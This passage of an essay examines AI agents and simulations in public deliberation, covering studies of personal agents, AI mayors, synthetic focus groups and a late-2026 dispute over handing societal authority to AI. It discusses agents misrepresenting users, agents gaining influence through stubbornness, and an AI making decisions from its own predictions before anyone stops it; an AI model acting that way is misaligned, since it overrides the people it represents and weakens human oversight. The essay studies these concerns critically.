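Personal agents could also join discussions. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website they built for this. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions without consulting the user, write an opinion for them and rank proposed group statements. Users can edit whatever their agents write, and a weekly email shows them a contribution that may have misrepresented them.

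Agents that wrote from their notes alone produced more uniform opinions than agents that first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suggest that the language model's own tendencies may have replaced what the agents knew about their users. Only 33 of the opinions they compared came from interviews on the topic, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

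Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A user who never reads what her agent writes has agreed to let it speak for her, but she hasn't approved its opinions. Correcting an agent's notes affects only future discussions, so earlier errors remain. Low and colleagues warn that agents like these could distort group decisions while making participation appear broad.

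People seem willing to use such agents, although most would rather speak for themselves. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans each tried three procedures for helping to divide AI safety budgets among competing priorities.

| Procedure | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Joining a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
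| Briefing an agent, which joined the discussion instead | 6.9 |
| Briefing a single AI, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Participants rated the first two procedures about equally fair. But neither discussion included other people, and participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans. They also changed their own preferred budgets slightly more after joining a discussion (15.4 percentage points on average) than after sending an agent (13.9 points). If discussion helps people form their judgments, those who send agents may miss a little of that help.

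About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system. Another part of the study gives some support to this worry. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing imaginary people, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the final budget if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or used Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those that used Mistral Large had less. Two residents with identical views, who would each have one vote in an ordinary ballot, could therefore have unequal influence because one used a different model or told her agent to be stubborn.

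Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say, and they caution against using them as a replacement.

### Voters and AI politicians

Personal agents would represent each citizen individually, while other projects have proposed a single AI politician for everyone. Voters have shown little interest in the latter. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. Similar projects in New Zealand, Denmark, Romania and Russia also attracted more media attention than electoral success.

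Support in Tama fell by 87%, but two elections in one city can't show why. The novelty may have worn off, or voters may have preferred the other candidates for unrelated reasons. Both elections also took place before most people had talked to a chatbot like ChatGPT.

Surveys suggest more openness to AI in government. In a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, 25% favored letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a study published in 2024, more than 60% of participants said they would approve of a system that gave an AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. But both asked about an AI's own judgment. Someone might reject an AI ruler but accept an agent that repeats her views, or trust an AI's expertise but doubt that it knows what she wants.

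### Simulated focus groups

Parties often test their messages on focus groups, in which about six to ten people discuss a topic with a moderator. Organizing these can take weeks, while a group simulated by AI can produce results within hours. In August 2026, as the American midterm campaigns intensified, Karpas (2026) interviewed two researchers for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* about the prospect of campaigns replacing real participants with AI-generated ones.

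One of them, Claudio Novelli, had helped write rules for when parties should do this. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) begins with the purpose of the focus group. A party that wants to learn how voters form and negotiate their political views needs real people talking to one another, even when the stakes are low. Simulated participants tend to be too agreeable, drift from their assigned characters and leave out minority opinions. Novelli told Karpas that leaving out minority opinions matters in politics because people with unusual views can change other people's minds.

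Novelli and colleagues allow simulations for narrower tasks, such as comparing many versions of a message. The evidence a party needs then depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

| How the party will use the result | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming within the party | AI characters, with or without data about real voters |
| Limited decisions that it can reverse, such as allocating staff | Simulations built from voter data, preferably with corrections from real people |
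| High-stakes decisions, such as paid advertising | Simulations corrected with input from real people, followed by tests on real voters |

In their example, a party has three possible messages for swing voters. It uses a simulation built from survey data to find the most promising ones, then holds three live sessions with real swing voters before deciding which to invest in.

Even careful use could have lasting effects. Factions within a party could run simulations repeatedly until one supported their position. Staff who rarely listen to voters could forget how to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm, and could not relearn it quickly in a crisis. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, the other researcher Karpas interviewed, worries that leaders will use AI to learn what the public thinks and repeat the results to the public, which may come to believe them. A simulation could then help create the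 opinions it was supposed to measure, much as a published forecast could decide the reservoir vote.

A political party mainly wants information from a focus group. If a future simulation could reproduce a live discussion perfectly, most of the reasons for requiring real participants would disappear, but the loss of skills and the danger of leaders shaping opinion would remain concerns. A government that acts on a simulation may need authority from the people it governs as well as information.

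### Limits on using simulations in government

Revel and Pénigaud would let governments use AI to understand what the public wants, but they oppose making its conclusions binding. They compare a good summary of public opinion to a compass, which suggests a direction without prescribing a route. Such a summary could show where people agree and where they still disagree, and help them reconsider their own views in light of others'. For example, an AI summary might show the council that many opponents of the reservoir object mainly to the compensation. The council could then improve its offer before holding a vote.

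Revel and Pénigaud's main reason, as in the example of the seven voters, is that every method for identifying a collective will relies on somebody's choices. Some systems look for statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. This can reveal common ground, but it could also pass over a proposal that most people favor. They also warn that officials could use an AI's account of the public's wishes to justify decisions already made.

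Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral findings, because the historical data used to test them may reflect past discrimination. They also argue that no one should simulate a population without its participation, and that asking people to comment on a finished simulation is not enough. The people affected should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, compare the results with their own experience, and have a formal chance to challenge the interpretation before it influences policy.

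For accountability, Luo and colleagues also want the official record to name who commissioned the simulation and who chose its scenarios. They say whoever commissioned it should not control the checks on its accuracy.

More accurate simulations would address only some of these concerns. Luo and colleagues point out that a model of immigrant communities could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to deport people. Greater accuracy would make both uses easier. With a perfect model of the forty valley residents, the council could learn what each family needs in a new home. It could also learn the smallest payment each would accept, or the week when they would be least able to organize a protest.

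But participation takes time, which simulations are meant to save, and some people are hard to involve. Luo and colleagues mention simulations that could improve evacuation plans for large events, but organizers may not know who will attend. They could consult people who have attended similar events, though the eventual crowd would then participate only indirectly.

### What elections miss

Supporters of AI representatives can reply that critics who point to these limits are comparing simulations with an ideal form of participation that seldom exists. Many people don't vote, and those who do often have little time to study the issues. A vote for Lula or Bolsonaro is also weak evidence of which of 67 proposals the voter supports. Citizens' assemblies allow more careful discussion, but as Low and colleagues observe, they are slow and expensive and include only a small part of the population.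 AI agents could extend participation to people who lack the time or access to take part themselves.

Anthis and colleagues add that agents could join more discussions than any person could, including technical ones that require training. They could also take part when a government or company can't share confidential information with the public. If nobody would otherwise ask for a citizen's views, an agent that predicts three-quarters of her choices correctly may be better than no representation.

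This argument is strongest for the many minor decisions a town makes each year. It is weaker for the reservoir, because a town can reasonably ask 1,000 adults one important question. The argument also depends on agents working well for the people elections miss. Those people would get the least accurate representatives if they are also the ones models predict worst.

An agent could also help people take part instead of answering for them. If it predicted that a resident would strongly oppose a plan she hadn't heard about, it could tell her about it before the vote. She would still decide for herself, and if the prediction was wrong, she would lose only a few minutes to reading.

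### The November 2026 dispute

On November 25, 2026, the news site Axios published a report about Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited people familiar with internal discussions who said a consensus had developed among some employees that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that once evidence shows self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, they say, refusing to give AI control would become irrational or even unethical once it could prevent disasters better than people can.

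Mills also cited earlier statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on a basis derived from human values. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

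Leaders of rival companies had spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

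Amodei responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Castro reports that Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

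Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, but he distinguished this from letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thought more automation was desirable in many such cases, but would slow or stop some uses to limit job losses or to prevent AI from developing more powerful systems too independently. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*.

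Castro suggests that the executives' positions may be closer than they sound, since their companies all automate increasingly complex work while calling for safeguards. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for the companies' attempt to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if given the chance.

The comparison with self-driving cars works best when people already agree on the goal. Nearly everyone wants fewer deaths on the road, so a car only has to be good at preventing them. The residents in the reservoir case disagree about what a good result would be, so better predictions alone would not settle the dispute.

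Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes. Opening the dam's gates during a storm is a task, while deciding whether to flood the valley is governing. Rationing water in a drought could be either. If the council has decided that the hospital comes first and lawns come last, an AI that allocates each day's supply is carrying out that decision. If the AI infers those priorities from its value model, it is also making the decision, even if the residents would have chosen the same ones. The economy in Amodei's 2024 essay raises the same problem, because deciding what to reward in people is a large part of governing them.

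People could also lose control without agreeing to hand it over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that financial and political systems will become too complicated for anyone to understand. A council that delegated one reasonable task after another to an AI might still vote on every decision but no longer know enough to question the AI's recommendations.

In response to the Axios report by Mills, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Such training is meant to keep people able to stop or correct an AI, but it does not settle what the AI may do based on a prediction that people would approve. An AI with a perfect model of the town could obey every order to stop and still make most of the town's decisions before anyone thought to tell it to stop.
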